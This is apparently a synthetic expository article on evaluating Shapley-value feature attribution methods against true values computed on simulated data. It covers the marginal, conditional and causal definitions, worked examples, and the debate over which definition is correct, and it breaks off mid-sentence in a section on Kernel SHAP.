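# Testing explanation methods by comparing estimated with true Shapley values on simulated data

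## Shapley values and what a simulation adds

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953. Since about 2010, machine learning researchers have used it to divide a model's prediction among the model's inputs, and it has become one of the most common ways to explain why a model gave a particular answer. Exact values take a lot of computing and, under one of the two usual definitions, depend on probability distributions that are unknown for real data, so practitioners estimate the values. To test the estimates, researchers simulate data from a process they specify, compute the true Shapley values from that process, and measure how far each method's estimates are from the true values.

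### Predictions and attributions

A predictive model takes input variables, called features, and returns a number. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, use the example of a model that predicts the probability that a person will crash a car. The features might be age, yearly mileage and years of driving. Suppose the model predicts 9 per cent for one driver, and its average prediction for everyone with a licence is 4 per cent. A feature attribution gives each feature a positive or negative number for its contribution to that prediction. Shapley attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, which here is 5 percentage points, so mileage might get +6, age +1 and years of driving −2.

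Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish this task from causal analysis. The +6 for mileage describes how the model produced its number. Using it to claim what would happen if the driver drove less requires further assumptions about where the data came from, and users rarely state those assumptions.

### The Shapley formula

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, introduce the formula through a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Write $v(S)$ for the profit when the group $S$ turns up. Game theorists call such a group a coalition. If employee $j$ joins it, profit changes by $v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)$. That change depends on who is already there: a second electrician adds less than the first. Shapley's answer is to average the change over all coalitions that $j$ could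 join. With $M$ players,

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,M\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

The sum runs over every coalition without $j$, including the empty one. The bracket is what $j$ adds to that coalition, and the fraction is its weight. If the players arrive one at a time, there are $M!$ possible orders, and in $|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!$ of them the members of $S$, and nobody else, arrive before $j$. The weight is therefore the share of orders in which $j$ joins exactly that coalition, so the weights add up to one.

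For three players Aas and colleagues write the sum out. The first player's value is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac13\bigl(v(123)-v(23)\bigr)+\tfrac16\bigl(v(12)-v(2)\bigr)+\tfrac16\bigl(v(13)-v(3)\bigr)+\tfrac13\bigl(v(1)-v(\emptyset)\bigr).$$

In a textbook game, players 1 and 2 each own a right-hand glove, player 3 owns a left-hand glove, and a pair sells for 1. Player 1 adds value only when joining player 3 alone, and so has a Shapley value of 1/6. The same is true of player 2. Player 3 receives the remaining 2/3.

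Shapley proved that this is the only division with four properties, known as axioms:

- Efficiency. The values add up to $v(\{1,\dots,M\}) - v(\emptyset)$, so nothing is left over. In the glove game they add up to 1.
- Symmetry. Two players who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same value, as the two owners of right-hand gloves do.
- Dummy. A player who adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
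- Linearity. If a game is a weighted sum of other games, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs. For a model that averages the predictions of two other models, this means averaging their attributions.

The formula needs the value of every coalition, and $M$ players form $2^M$ of them. That makes 8 coalitions for three features, 256 for eight, 1,024 for ten and 16,384 for fourteen. Aas and colleagues consider exact calculation feasible up to about ten features. Beyond that, software uses a sample of the coalitions, which adds noise. Many of the simulation studies use few features to avoid this noise.

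### What a model predicts from part of its input

Most models cannot run with half their features missing, so computing Shapley values requires a value function, which defines what the model "predicts" when only some features are known. For one case with feature values $x^*$, $v(S)$ is the expected output of the model $f$ when only the features in coalition $S$ are known. Two definitions of this expected output are the most widely used.

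The conditional value function lets the unknown features, written $x_{\bar S}$, follow their distribution given the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x) \mid x_S = x_S^*\bigr] = \int f(x_S^*, x_{\bar S})\, p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S = x_S^*)\, dx_{\bar S}.$$

The marginal value function draws the unknown features from their overall distribution, whatever the known ones are:

$$v(S) = \int f(x_S^*, x_{\bar S})\, p(x_{\bar S})\, dx_{\bar S}.$$

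Using the first value function in Shapley's formula gives conditional Shapley values, also called observational. Using the second gives marginal Shapley values, also called interventional. Sarpong and Commey note that the two value functions agree only when the features are independent of each other. For a linear model with independent features, Aas and colleagues derive the Shapley value of feature $j$ as $\beta_j(x_j^* - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$, its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average.

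The conditional and marginal definitions give different Shapley values when features are dependent. Chen and colleagues describe a model that uses a person's body mass index but not their weight. Under the conditional definition, learning the weight narrows down the plausible values of body mass index, which moves the expected prediction, so weight gets credit. Under the marginal definition, learning the weight doesn't change the expected prediction, so weight gets zero. The drawback of the marginal definition is that it evaluates the model on unrealistic combinations of weight and body mass index. Both definitions divide the same total among the features, because both start from the average prediction at $v(\emptyset)$ and end at $f(x^*)$ when all features are known.

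Some of the confusion between the conditional and marginal expectations comes from the paper that made the method popular. According to Chen and colleagues, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee defined the game in 2017 using the conditional expectation, then suggested the marginal one because the conditional one was hard to compute.

Conditional values are harder to estimate from data than marginal ones. For a marginal value, an analyst keeps the known values of the case, fills in the rest from randomly chosen rows of the training data, and averages the predictions, which works with any reasonable data set. For a conditional value, the analyst needs rows that match the case on the known features. Chen and colleagues give the example of a height of 5.879 feet, which hardly anyone in a data set has exactly, so the average may be based on a single person. Accepting heights within 0.025 feet helps, but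 the analyst must then choose what counts as similar, and matches become scarce again once the coalition contains several features. The same problem arises for every coalition except the empty and the full one, so eight features require 254 separate conditional expectations.

Researchers have fitted many kinds of model to approximate this quantity. Checking the approximations on real data is hard because the true value is unknown. Chen and colleagues give synthetic Gaussian data as an example of a simple case where it is known, and the tests start with such data.

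### The test as a recipe

A simulation begins with a generating process, which consists of a joint distribution of the features, a generating function that turns features into an outcome, and random noise added to that outcome. In *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) ran the test in a form that later work has reused, and their settings illustrate the steps.

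1. Choose a distribution for the features. Olsen and colleagues took eight Gaussian features with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between features $i$ and $j$ is $\rho^{|i-j|}$, so neighbours resemble each other most, and $\rho$ takes the values 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 in turn.
2. Choose a generating function. One of theirs is a weighted sum of the eight features plus two products, $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$. The noise has variance 1.
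3. Draw the data: 1,000 rows for training and 250 for testing.
4. Fit a model to the training rows. This fitted model is the thing to explain.
5. For every test row and every coalition, compute $v(S)$ for the fitted model from the known distribution. Olsen and colleagues draw the unknown features many times, for instance 10,000, from their true conditional distribution and average the predictions.
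6. Put these numbers into Shapley's formula. The results are the true Shapley values.
7. Give each estimator the fitted model and the training rows, but not the generating process, and measure how far its answers lie from the true values.

Step 5 is impossible with real data, while the other steps are ordinary modelling. It also takes the most computation, with 635 million evaluations of the model (254 coalitions × 250 test rows × 10,000 draws). A true value computed by sampling still has a little random error, which more draws can make as small as needed. With only three features, Aas and colleagues could use numerical integration instead, but they used sampling for ten. Sometimes algebra gives the true value with no sampling error. For example, the simulations in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) use Gaussian features and a linear model, for which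 the true value has a closed form.

### Why the features are usually Gaussian

The Gaussian distribution is popular here because all of its conditional distributions are Gaussian too, with known formulas. Let the features have mean vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and split both into the blocks that belong to the known features $S$ and the unknown ones $\bar S$. The matrix $B = \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$ contains the slopes from a linear regression of the unknown features on the known ones. Given $x_S = x_S^*$, the unknown features have mean and covariance

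$$\mu_{\bar S \mid S} = \mu_{\bar S} + B\,(x_S^* - \mu_S),$$

$$\Sigma_{\bar S \mid S} = \Sigma_{\bar S \bar S} - B\,\Sigma_{S \bar S}.$$

The first line starts from the ordinary average of the unknown features and shifts it according to how far the known values are from their own averages and how strongly the two groups vary together. The second line subtracts the variance that the known features explain. For two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the formulas give a mean of $\rho x_1^*$ and a variance of $1-\rho^2$. If $\rho = 0.9$ and the first feature is 2, the second has a mean of 1.8 and a variance of 0.19.

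The conditional covariance does not depend on the values $x_S^*$, so one matrix calculation per coalition is enough for all test rows. If the model is linear, no draws are needed, because replacing the unknown features with their conditional mean gives $v(S)$ exactly.

Other distributions also have workable conditionals. Olsen and colleagues mention the Burr distribution, which covers only positive values, and the generalized hyperbolic distribution, which can be skewed and heavy-tailed. Gaussian data remain the default, which favors estimators that assume Gaussian features, because that assumption is correct in the simulation but would seldom hold for real tabular data. Olsen and Christensen (2026) point out this advantage in their own comparison in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*.

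### Measuring the gap

The standard yardstick is the mean absolute error, or MAE. It averages the absolute difference between true and estimated Shapley values over the $M$ features and the $N$ test rows:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\bigl|\phi_{j,\text{true}}(x^{[i]}) - \hat\phi_{j}(x^{[i]})\bigr|.$$

The MAE has the units of the prediction, so a value of 0.1 is small if typical attributions are around 5 and large if they are around 0.1. It also doesn't show the pattern of the errors. Suppose three features have true values of 2.0, −0.5 and 0.5, and an estimator returns 1.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The MAE is 0.4, which doesn't show that the second feature's attribution has the wrong sign. When an estimator obeys the efficiency axiom and starts from the correct average prediction, its errors within one prediction sum to zero, as they do here, so any credit it wrongly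 takes from one feature goes to others. Some studies add a rank correlation, which checks whether the estimator puts the features in the right order.

Without true values there is no MAE. For real data Olsen and Christensen use a substitute that Frye and colleagues proposed, the squared difference between the full prediction $f(x)$ and the estimated $\hat v(S)$, averaged over coalitions and test rows. It works because the expected squared difference splits into two parts when $v$ is the conditional expectation:

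$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-\hat v)^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-v)^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(v-\hat v)^2\bigr].$$

The first part is the same for every estimator, so a lower score means a better estimate of $v$. But the size of the first part is unknown on real data, so the substitute can rank estimators without showing how far the best one is from the truth.

### Where a gap can come from

An estimator may use a different value function from the one used to compute the true Shapley values. Kernel SHAP, the widely used estimator from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, treats features as independent in its original form, so it estimates marginal Shapley values. If a test takes conditional values as the truth and its features are correlated, Kernel SHAP's estimates will generally differ from the true values no matter how much data it receives. Whether that difference counts as an error depends on whether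 the user wanted marginal or conditional values, and researchers disagree about which to use.

A "true" Shapley value is true only for a stated model and a stated value function. Shapley's uniqueness theorem starts from a given game and does not determine which game represents a model. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) observe in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* that the literature has therefore produced many Shapley values, which differ in how they use the model, the training data and the context of the explanation. Each satisfies the axioms relative to its own game. In one simulation in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, the model ignores the second feature, which is correlated with the first. The importance of the second feature across the whole population is 1.28 in the conditional version and 0 in the marginal version, and both values are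 exact for their own games.

Even with the right target, an estimator of conditional values has to learn the conditional distributions from the training rows, and may learn them badly. A Gaussian formula applied to skewed data gives the wrong spread for the unknown features, and a flexible method may have too few rows to learn from. *Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution* (2024) separates this approximation error from the statistical error that comes from averaging only $K$ random draws. The bound on the statistical error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so halving it takes four times as many draws. More draws don't reduce the approximation error, because they come from the same wrong distribution.

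Sampling error can come from using too few draws or from leaving out coalitions when $2^M$ is too large. Repeating the whole simulation helps to distinguish this noise from systematic error, and *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) separates the two by reporting its errors as squared bias plus variance. Random draws add variance, a wrong value function adds bias, and a poorly learned distribution can add both.

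The fitted model may also differ from the generating function. By design, the recipe above does not detect this difference, because its true values are the Shapley values of the fitted model. An estimator can therefore reach an MAE of nearly zero while explaining a model that learned the wrong relationship. The dependence on the fitted model also limits comparisons between experiments. When Olsen and colleagues enlarged the training set, the MAE tended to fall, but they warn against comparing the scores directly, because a new training set produces a new fitted model and therefore new true values.

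Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, bring this last gap into the measurement. They study the importance of features across a population rather than in single predictions, and they split the total error in two:

$$\psi - \hat\phi = (\psi - \phi) + (\phi - \hat\phi).$$

Here $\psi$ is the importance in the population, $\phi$ the importance that the fitted model implies, and $\hat\phi$ the estimate. The first bracket is model error, which arises when a model is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship, or has seen too little training data. The second is estimation error. The two errors can have opposite signs and partly cancel, and the study reports only their total. The simulations in *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* avoid model error by explaining the generating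 function itself. This isn't possible with real data, where only a trained model is available to explain.

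## Two correlated features worked by hand, and the dispute over which answer is true

Even a model with two features, which is small enough to work through completely, can have several different "true" Shapley values for the same prediction. One example is $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$, where both features are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The case to explain is $x^* = (1, -1)$, for which the model predicts $2 - 1 = 1$. The average prediction is 0, so the two Shapley values must add up to 1.

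### Three answers for one prediction

Two features form four coalitions. Under every definition, $v(\emptyset) = 0$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = 1$, so the definitions differ only in $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$, the values of the coalitions with one known feature.

Under the marginal definition, knowing one feature's value doesn't change the mean used for the other, which stays at 0. So $v(\{1\}) = 2 \cdot 1 + 0 = 2$ and $v(\{2\}) = 2 \cdot 0 - 1 = -1$.

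Under the conditional definition, the unknown feature's mean is 0.8 times the known feature's value, so $v(\{1\}) = 2 + 0.8 = 2.8$ and $v(\{2\}) = 2 \cdot (-0.8) - 1 = -2.6$.

Under a third definition, $v$ is the model's average output after someone intervenes to set the known features to their values. Suppose $x_1$ causes $x_2$, as the season affects the temperature. Setting $x_1$ to 1 then shifts the average of $x_2$ to 0.8, so $v(\{1\}) = 2.8$ as before. Setting $x_2$ to −1 doesn't change $x_1$, just as heating a room doesn't change the season, so $v(\{2\}) = -1$.

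With two players, Shapley's formula averages over the two orders in which they can arrive:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl(v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\bigr) + \tfrac12\bigl(v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr).$$

For the conditional definition this gives $\tfrac12(2.8) + \tfrac12(1 + 2.6) = 3.2$. The full results are:

| Definition | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
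| Marginal | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Conditional | 0 | 2.8 | −2.6 | 1 | 3.2 | −2.2 |
| Causal, $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | 0 | 2.8 | −1 | 1 | 2.4 | −1.4 |

Each pair sums to 1, and none of the numbers contains estimation error. The conditional values are large because the case is unusual. Given $x_1 = 1$, the second feature has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6, so its value of −1 is three standard deviations below the mean.

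### How correlation moves the credit

The same steps work for any linear model $f(x) = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ and any correlation $\rho$. The conditional value function gives $v(\{1\}) = (b_1 + \rho b_2)x_1$ and $v(\{2\}) = (b_2 + \rho b_1)x_2$, and Shapley's formula turns these into

$$\phi_1 = b_1x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}(b_2x_1 - b_1x_2), \qquad \phi_2 = b_2x_2 - \frac{\rho}{2}(b_2x_1 - b_1x_2).$$

The leading terms, $b_1x_1$ and $b_2x_2$, are the marginal values. The remaining term is credit that the conditional definition transfers from the second feature to the first. Here it is $0.4 \cdot (1 + 2) = 1.2$.

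The direction of the transfer depends on the point being explained. At $(1, 1)$, a much more typical point when the correlation is 0.8, the transfer is −0.4 and the conditional values are 1.6 and 1.4, closer together than the marginal values of 2 and 1. At $(2, 1)$ the transfer is zero, so the two definitions agree despite the correlation. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, considered a similar case with three features, $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at the point $(1, 1, 1)$. With independent features, the values are 1, 2 and 3. If only $x_2$ and $x_3$ are correlated, the formula above gives them $2 + \rho/2$ and $3 - \rho/2$, so both approach 2.5 as the correlation approaches 1.

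If the model ignores the second feature, so that $b_2 = 0$, then $f(x) = 2x_1$ and the prediction is 2. The marginal values are 2 and 0. The conditional values are 2.8 and −0.8, so the second feature gets a nonzero value even though deleting it would not change any prediction. The −0.8 is the average of $x_2$'s contributions over the two orders in which the features can be added. When $x_2$ is added first, learning that $x_2 = -1$ lowers the expected $x_1$ to −0.8 and the expected prediction from 0 to −1.6. When $x_2$ is added second, $x_1$ is already known and $x_2$ contributes nothing.

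### The objection to crediting an unused feature

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show how this could affect an audit. Their model recommends whether a moving company should hire an applicant. It takes two yes-or-no features, being male and being a good lifter. It recommends every man and no woman. In the applicant pool, 50 per cent are men who lift well, 40 per cent are men who don't, 10 per cent are women who don't, and none are women who do.

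The average recommendation is 0.9, and a man who lifts well scores 1, leaving 0.1 to divide between the two features. The marginal definition gives 0.1 to being male and nothing to lifting, because the model uses only sex. The conditional definition, which Merrick and Taly call SHAP after the formula in the 2017 paper, gives 0.05 to each. Every good lifter in the pool is a man, so learning that someone lifts well already raises the expected recommendation to 1. An auditor who read the conditional values would think the model uses sex and lifting equally.

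The marginal side's fullest argument comes from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They separate the features of a real object from the inputs that someone plugs into a program. Whatever causes what in the world, the inputs cause the program's output. To find out what an input does, one overwrites it and lets the other inputs vary as they usually do. In the notation of causal inference, $do(\cdot)$ marks a value that someone sets rather than observes, and their result is

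$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],$$

where $Y$ is the program's output. The right-hand side is the marginal value function, which is why many researchers call it interventional. If this is correct, the marginal expectation that Lundberg and Lee used as a shortcut was the right quantity all along. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to stop others from "improving" SHAP with better conditional estimates, and they name Aas and colleagues among those who had tried.

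Shapley's dummy axiom doesn't settle the dispute, because it applies to the game, and in the conditional game the ignored feature does add something to the empty coalition. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* restates the axiom for the model, so that a feature the function never references must get zero. Conditional values violate this stronger version. In the paper's example, a linear model of diabetes progression uses three of ten features, but the other seven also received nonzero conditional values.

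Conditional Shapley values also depend on which features the analyst includes as players, as Sivill and Flach (2023) point out in *Shapley Sets*. Let $x_1$ and $x_3$ be independent fair coin flips, let $x_2$ be an exact copy of $x_3$, and let the model be $x_1 + x_3$. When all three features equal 1 and only $x_1$ and $x_3$ are players, each gets 0.5. If $x_2$ is added as a third player, $x_1$ still gets 0.5, but $x_2$ and $x_3$ get 0.25 each. $x_3$ now looks half as important as $x_1$, even though the model's predictions haven't changed.

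Marginal values also depend on the data, however. Merrick and Taly's second model recommends only men who lift well, so it treats its two features alike. For the same applicant, the marginal values are 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting, because 90 per cent of the pool is male and only half lifts well. Janzing and colleagues discuss a similar example and find the asymmetry reasonable, because a feature value far from its average explains more of the prediction's distance from the average prediction.

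### The objection to impossible inputs

The marginal $v(\{1\})$ pairs $x_1 = 1$ with values of $x_2$ from the whole population, including values such as −2. At a correlation of 0.8, that is more than four standard deviations below the mean of $x_2$ given $x_1 = 1$. A linear model extends its straight line to such points, but a flexible model has no training data there and may return anything.

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) measured the damage on simulated data with a known answer. They generated 10,000 points, each with 20 features. In 99 per cent of the points, every feature is a noisy reading of one hidden binary variable. In the other 1 per cent, the first five features are centred on the opposite value, so a good explanation of such an outlier should give those five the largest Shapley values. An isolation forest, a tree-based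 outlier detector, classified every point correctly. The team then computed both kinds of Shapley value by sampling from the known distribution.

The marginal values failed to rank the five odd features highest for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. The conditional values failed far less often. The errors arose because the marginal calculation splices together points with different hidden values. These splices are themselves outliers, and the forest flagged them even when the five odd features were not in the coalition. Marginal values do correctly describe how the forest responds to spliced inputs, as a defender could point out, but in this test that response was a poor guide to why a real point was unusual.

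Developers can also use a model's behavior on impossible inputs to hide its dependence on a feature. Suppose the correlation in the worked example were exactly 1. The models $2x_1 + x_2$, $3x_1$ and $3x_2$ would then give the same output in every case that can occur. At $(1, 1)$ their marginal values would be $(2, 1)$, $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$, while the conditional values would be $(1.5, 1.5)$ for all three. Frye and colleagues exploited this with a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They trained it further with a penalty on its dependence on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5 per cent of the data, but the marginal importance of sex fell to zero. The conditional values were similar for the two networks.

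An argument from probability theory also favors the conditional value function. If $f(x)$ estimates the expected outcome given all the features, then $v(S)$ should estimate it given the features in $S$, and the estimates for different coalitions should be consistent with each other. Among all cases with $x_1 = 1$, the predictions of $2x_1 + x_2$ average 2.8. For the coalition containing only $x_1$, the conditional value function returns 2.8 and the marginal one returns 2. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves that, for a given distribution of the features, conditioning is the only way to drop features that respects Bayes' rule and the additivity of probabilities.

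The theorem doesn't specify which distribution to use, though. In the two-feature example, the marginal values satisfy the same rules under a distribution in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent. The theorem therefore rules out the marginal values only if $v(S)$ is meant to be a forecast from partial information about the actual world. Janzing and colleagues would not accept that premise, because they want $v(S)$ to measure how a program responds when its inputs are overwritten.

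*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the "indirect influence" debate and finds serious problems on both sides, since conditional values require modeling how the features depend on each other and marginal values require querying the model outside its data. Much of the disagreement seems to be about whether using a feature means taking it as an input or drawing on the information it contains. Chen, Janizek and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to data on 25,535 people from a US health survey. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, which received no marginal credit but some conditional credit. They consider this useful for detecting bias, since a model can depend on a sensitive feature through its correlates after developers have removed it. *The many Shapley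 values for model explanation* describes the same behavior as a false alarm that could lead an auditor to believe the model is sensitive to a feature that is not one of its inputs.

### Intervening on the world

The third row of the table comes from *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020), which uses the value function $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$. The expression looks like the one from Janzing and colleagues, but the intervention happens in the world instead of at the program's input, so changing one feature also changes the features it affects. In the worked example, $x_1$ gets a direct effect of 2 and an indirect effect of 0.4. The indirect effect is half of the 0.8 that $x_1$ adds by raising $x_2$, because that 0.8 appears in only one of the two orders.

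The answer therefore depends on the causal structure, which can't be determined from the joint distribution of the two features. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$ instead, the values for the same case are $(2.8, -1.8)$. If a hidden common cause produces the correlation, setting one feature doesn't change the other, so the marginal pair, $(2, -1)$, is causally correct. If the two features influence each other, the conditional pair, $(3.2, -2.2)$, is causally correct.

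Heskes and colleagues illustrate their method with a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. They picked a day in October and a day in December 2012, both at about 13 degrees Celsius, with predictions of 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal values attribute both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal values also attribute part of each prediction to the season, because 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. The right answer is not known, and the argument rests on which explanation people find natural. Heskes and colleagues call for user studies to check this.

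An earlier proposal, *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), keeps the conditional value function but averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, only one order remains in the worked example, and the values are $(2.8, -1.8)$. Heskes and colleagues object that this version is unstable. In their example, a model computes the exclusive-or of two independent binary features and currently outputs 1, so each feature gets 1/4. If the analyst declares that $x_1$ precedes $x_2$, with a causal effect of zero strength, the asymmetric values jump to 0 and 1/2.

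All of these causal methods need knowledge from outside the data. Heskes and colleagues ask for a partial causal ordering and a judgment about hidden common causes. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) still assumes the analyst knows the causal graph.

### Loans and leukemia genes

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the analyst's purpose. They recommend marginal values for explanations that are "true to the model" and conditional values for those that are "true to the data", and they ran one experiment for each purpose.

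For the model, they trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict whether a borrower would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, once under each definition. Then they replaced up to ten features with their averages, one at a time from the top of the ranking, and recorded the model's predicted log odds of default after each step. A useful explanation should bring the log odds down quickly. The marginal ranking brought them down much faster than the conditional ranking, though the paper shows this only as curves, without summary numbers.

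The design practically guarantees this result. A logistic regression is linear in the log odds, so replacing feature $j$ by its average $\mu_j$ removes exactly $\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, which is the feature's marginal Shapley value. Similarly, in the worked example, resetting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the prediction by 2, and resetting $x_2$ to 0 raises it by 1. The experiment confirms that marginal values measure the effect of changing one input while holding the rest fixed. A real applicant who pays off a debt may change several features at once, and then the causal relations between them matter.

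They used measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of their values plus Gaussian noise, so the features are real and the generating function is known. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. At every position in the list, the conditional ranking had found more of the 40 true genes than the marginal ranking. Both did better than a random order, which would find about 4 of the 40 in the first 100.

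The Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. If it drops a gene that affects the response, that gene's marginal Shapley value is zero, but its conditional value is nonzero because of the correlated genes that the Lasso kept. Correlated genes with no effect on the response also get nonzero conditional values, so the net gain is an empirical finding about this data set and does not follow from the definition alone.

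A follow-up in the same paper weakens the case for conditional values. The team replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, whose penalty lets correlated features share the weight. Marginal values for the Elastic Net recovered more true genes than those for the Lasso, and did about as well as conditional values for the Lasso. Tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while estimating the matrices for the conditional values took six hours on a 2018 laptop.

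### Whether the application settles it

In the experiments, each definition did better on a measure that matched its question, which supports the conclusion in a limited form. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) assigns definitions to questions in much the same way, with marginal values for explaining a model, conditional values for explaining the system around it, and causal values when the data come from a causal process.

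But every model in the 2020 experiments is linear. Critics of marginal values mainly object that models can give erratic outputs on impossible inputs, and a linear model can't do this the way a neural network can. The isolation forest in Frye and colleagues' test shows that the problem does occur in other models. Someone who wants an explanation to be true to a nonlinear model still has to decide whether it should account for the model's outputs on impossible inputs.

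Naming the application doesn't always show which question is being asked. Chen, Janizek and colleagues give credit risk as an example of when to use marginal values. Sarpong and Commey note that Aas and colleagues argued for conditional values in risk management, because marginal values rely on cases that never occur in the data. A lender checking for discrimination may want to know whether the model uses an applicant's sex directly, or whether its decisions vary with sex through other features, and these questions call for different definitions. The advice seems right, but "credit risk" is too broad a description to apply it.

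The choice of definition also shows little sign so far of helping the people who read the explanations. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight Shapley definitions, including marginal and conditional ones, with 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts. In 3,735 reviews, the participants judged risk cases with or without an explanation. No definition improved their performance. Explanations did make them more confident, which worried the researchers because confidence without accuracy can lead people to defer to a model when they shouldn't. The study used fast approximations and built its conditional values from background cases near the one under review, as a company might in practice. Exact conditional values might have done better.

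### Exact for one definition, wrong for another

For a simulation study, the choice of definition can reverse the ranking of two estimators. Suppose one estimator returns $(2, -1)$ for the worked example and another returns $(3.2, -2.2)$. Their mean absolute errors are:

| True values taken from | Estimate $(2, -1)$ | Estimate $(3.2, -2.2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal definition | 0 | 1.2 |
| Conditional definition | 1.2 | 0 |
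| Causal definition, $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Two papers from 2019 disagree in this way. Aas and colleagues took conditional values as the truth and found the original Kernel SHAP inaccurate when features are dependent. Janzing and colleagues explained linear models and took $\beta_j(x_j^* - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$ as the truth. They simulated Gaussian data with three features and then with ten, fixing some coefficients at zero and drawing the rest at random. The three-feature version had 1,000 runs. They computed marginal values with the SHAP package and conditional values with shapr, an R package that implements the methods of Aas and colleagues. By their standard, the marginal values were accurate and the conditional values were not.

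Janzing and colleagues repeated the comparison on real smartphone sensor data. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four sensor features at random and fitted a linear model that predicts one from the other three. Marginal values again had smaller errors than shapr's estimates. This was almost inevitable, because the formula used as the truth gives the marginal Shapley value for a linear model. The errors reported for shapr therefore mostly reflect the difference between marginal and conditional Shapley values, and are little evidence of how well shapr estimates the conditional ones, which it is designed to do.

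Current software packages still differ in which values they compute. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for explaining tree-based models, compute marginal values by default, while shapr offers a broad range of conditional estimators.

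## Kernel SHAP tested on dependent features, 2019 to 2021

In March 2019, Aas and colleagues at the Norwegian Computing Center posted a study of how Kernel SHAP loses accuracy by treating features as independent. To their knowledge, nobody had yet examined how dependence between features affects Shapley explanations. They simulated dependent features, took conditional Shapley values as the truth, and compared the original Kernel SHAP with several replacements of their own. A revised version appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2021, and Olsen and Christensen were still extending the design in 2026.

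Kernel SHAP first estimates $v(S)$ for each coalition. It then turns these estimates into Shapley values by finding the numbers $\phi_0, \dots, \phi_M$ that minimize

$$\sum_{S} k(M,S)\Bigl(v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{j \in S}\phi_j\Bigr)^2, \qquad k(M,S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}.$$

The weight $k$ is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, which forces the solution to match the average prediction and the prediction being explained. If the sum covers every coalition, the solution equals Shapley's formula exactly. Aas and colleagues used every coalition, so this calculation added no error. The independence assumption enters only through $v(S)$, because Kernel SHAP fills in the unknown features from random training rows. Aas and colleagues changed only how the method fills in these features.

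### Drawing the unknown features

A replacement for the original Kernel SHAP's sampling method has to draw values for the unknown features that fit the known ones. In the two-feature example with a correlation of 0.8, its draws of $x_2$ should average 0.8 when $x_1 = 1$, whereas the original's average 0.

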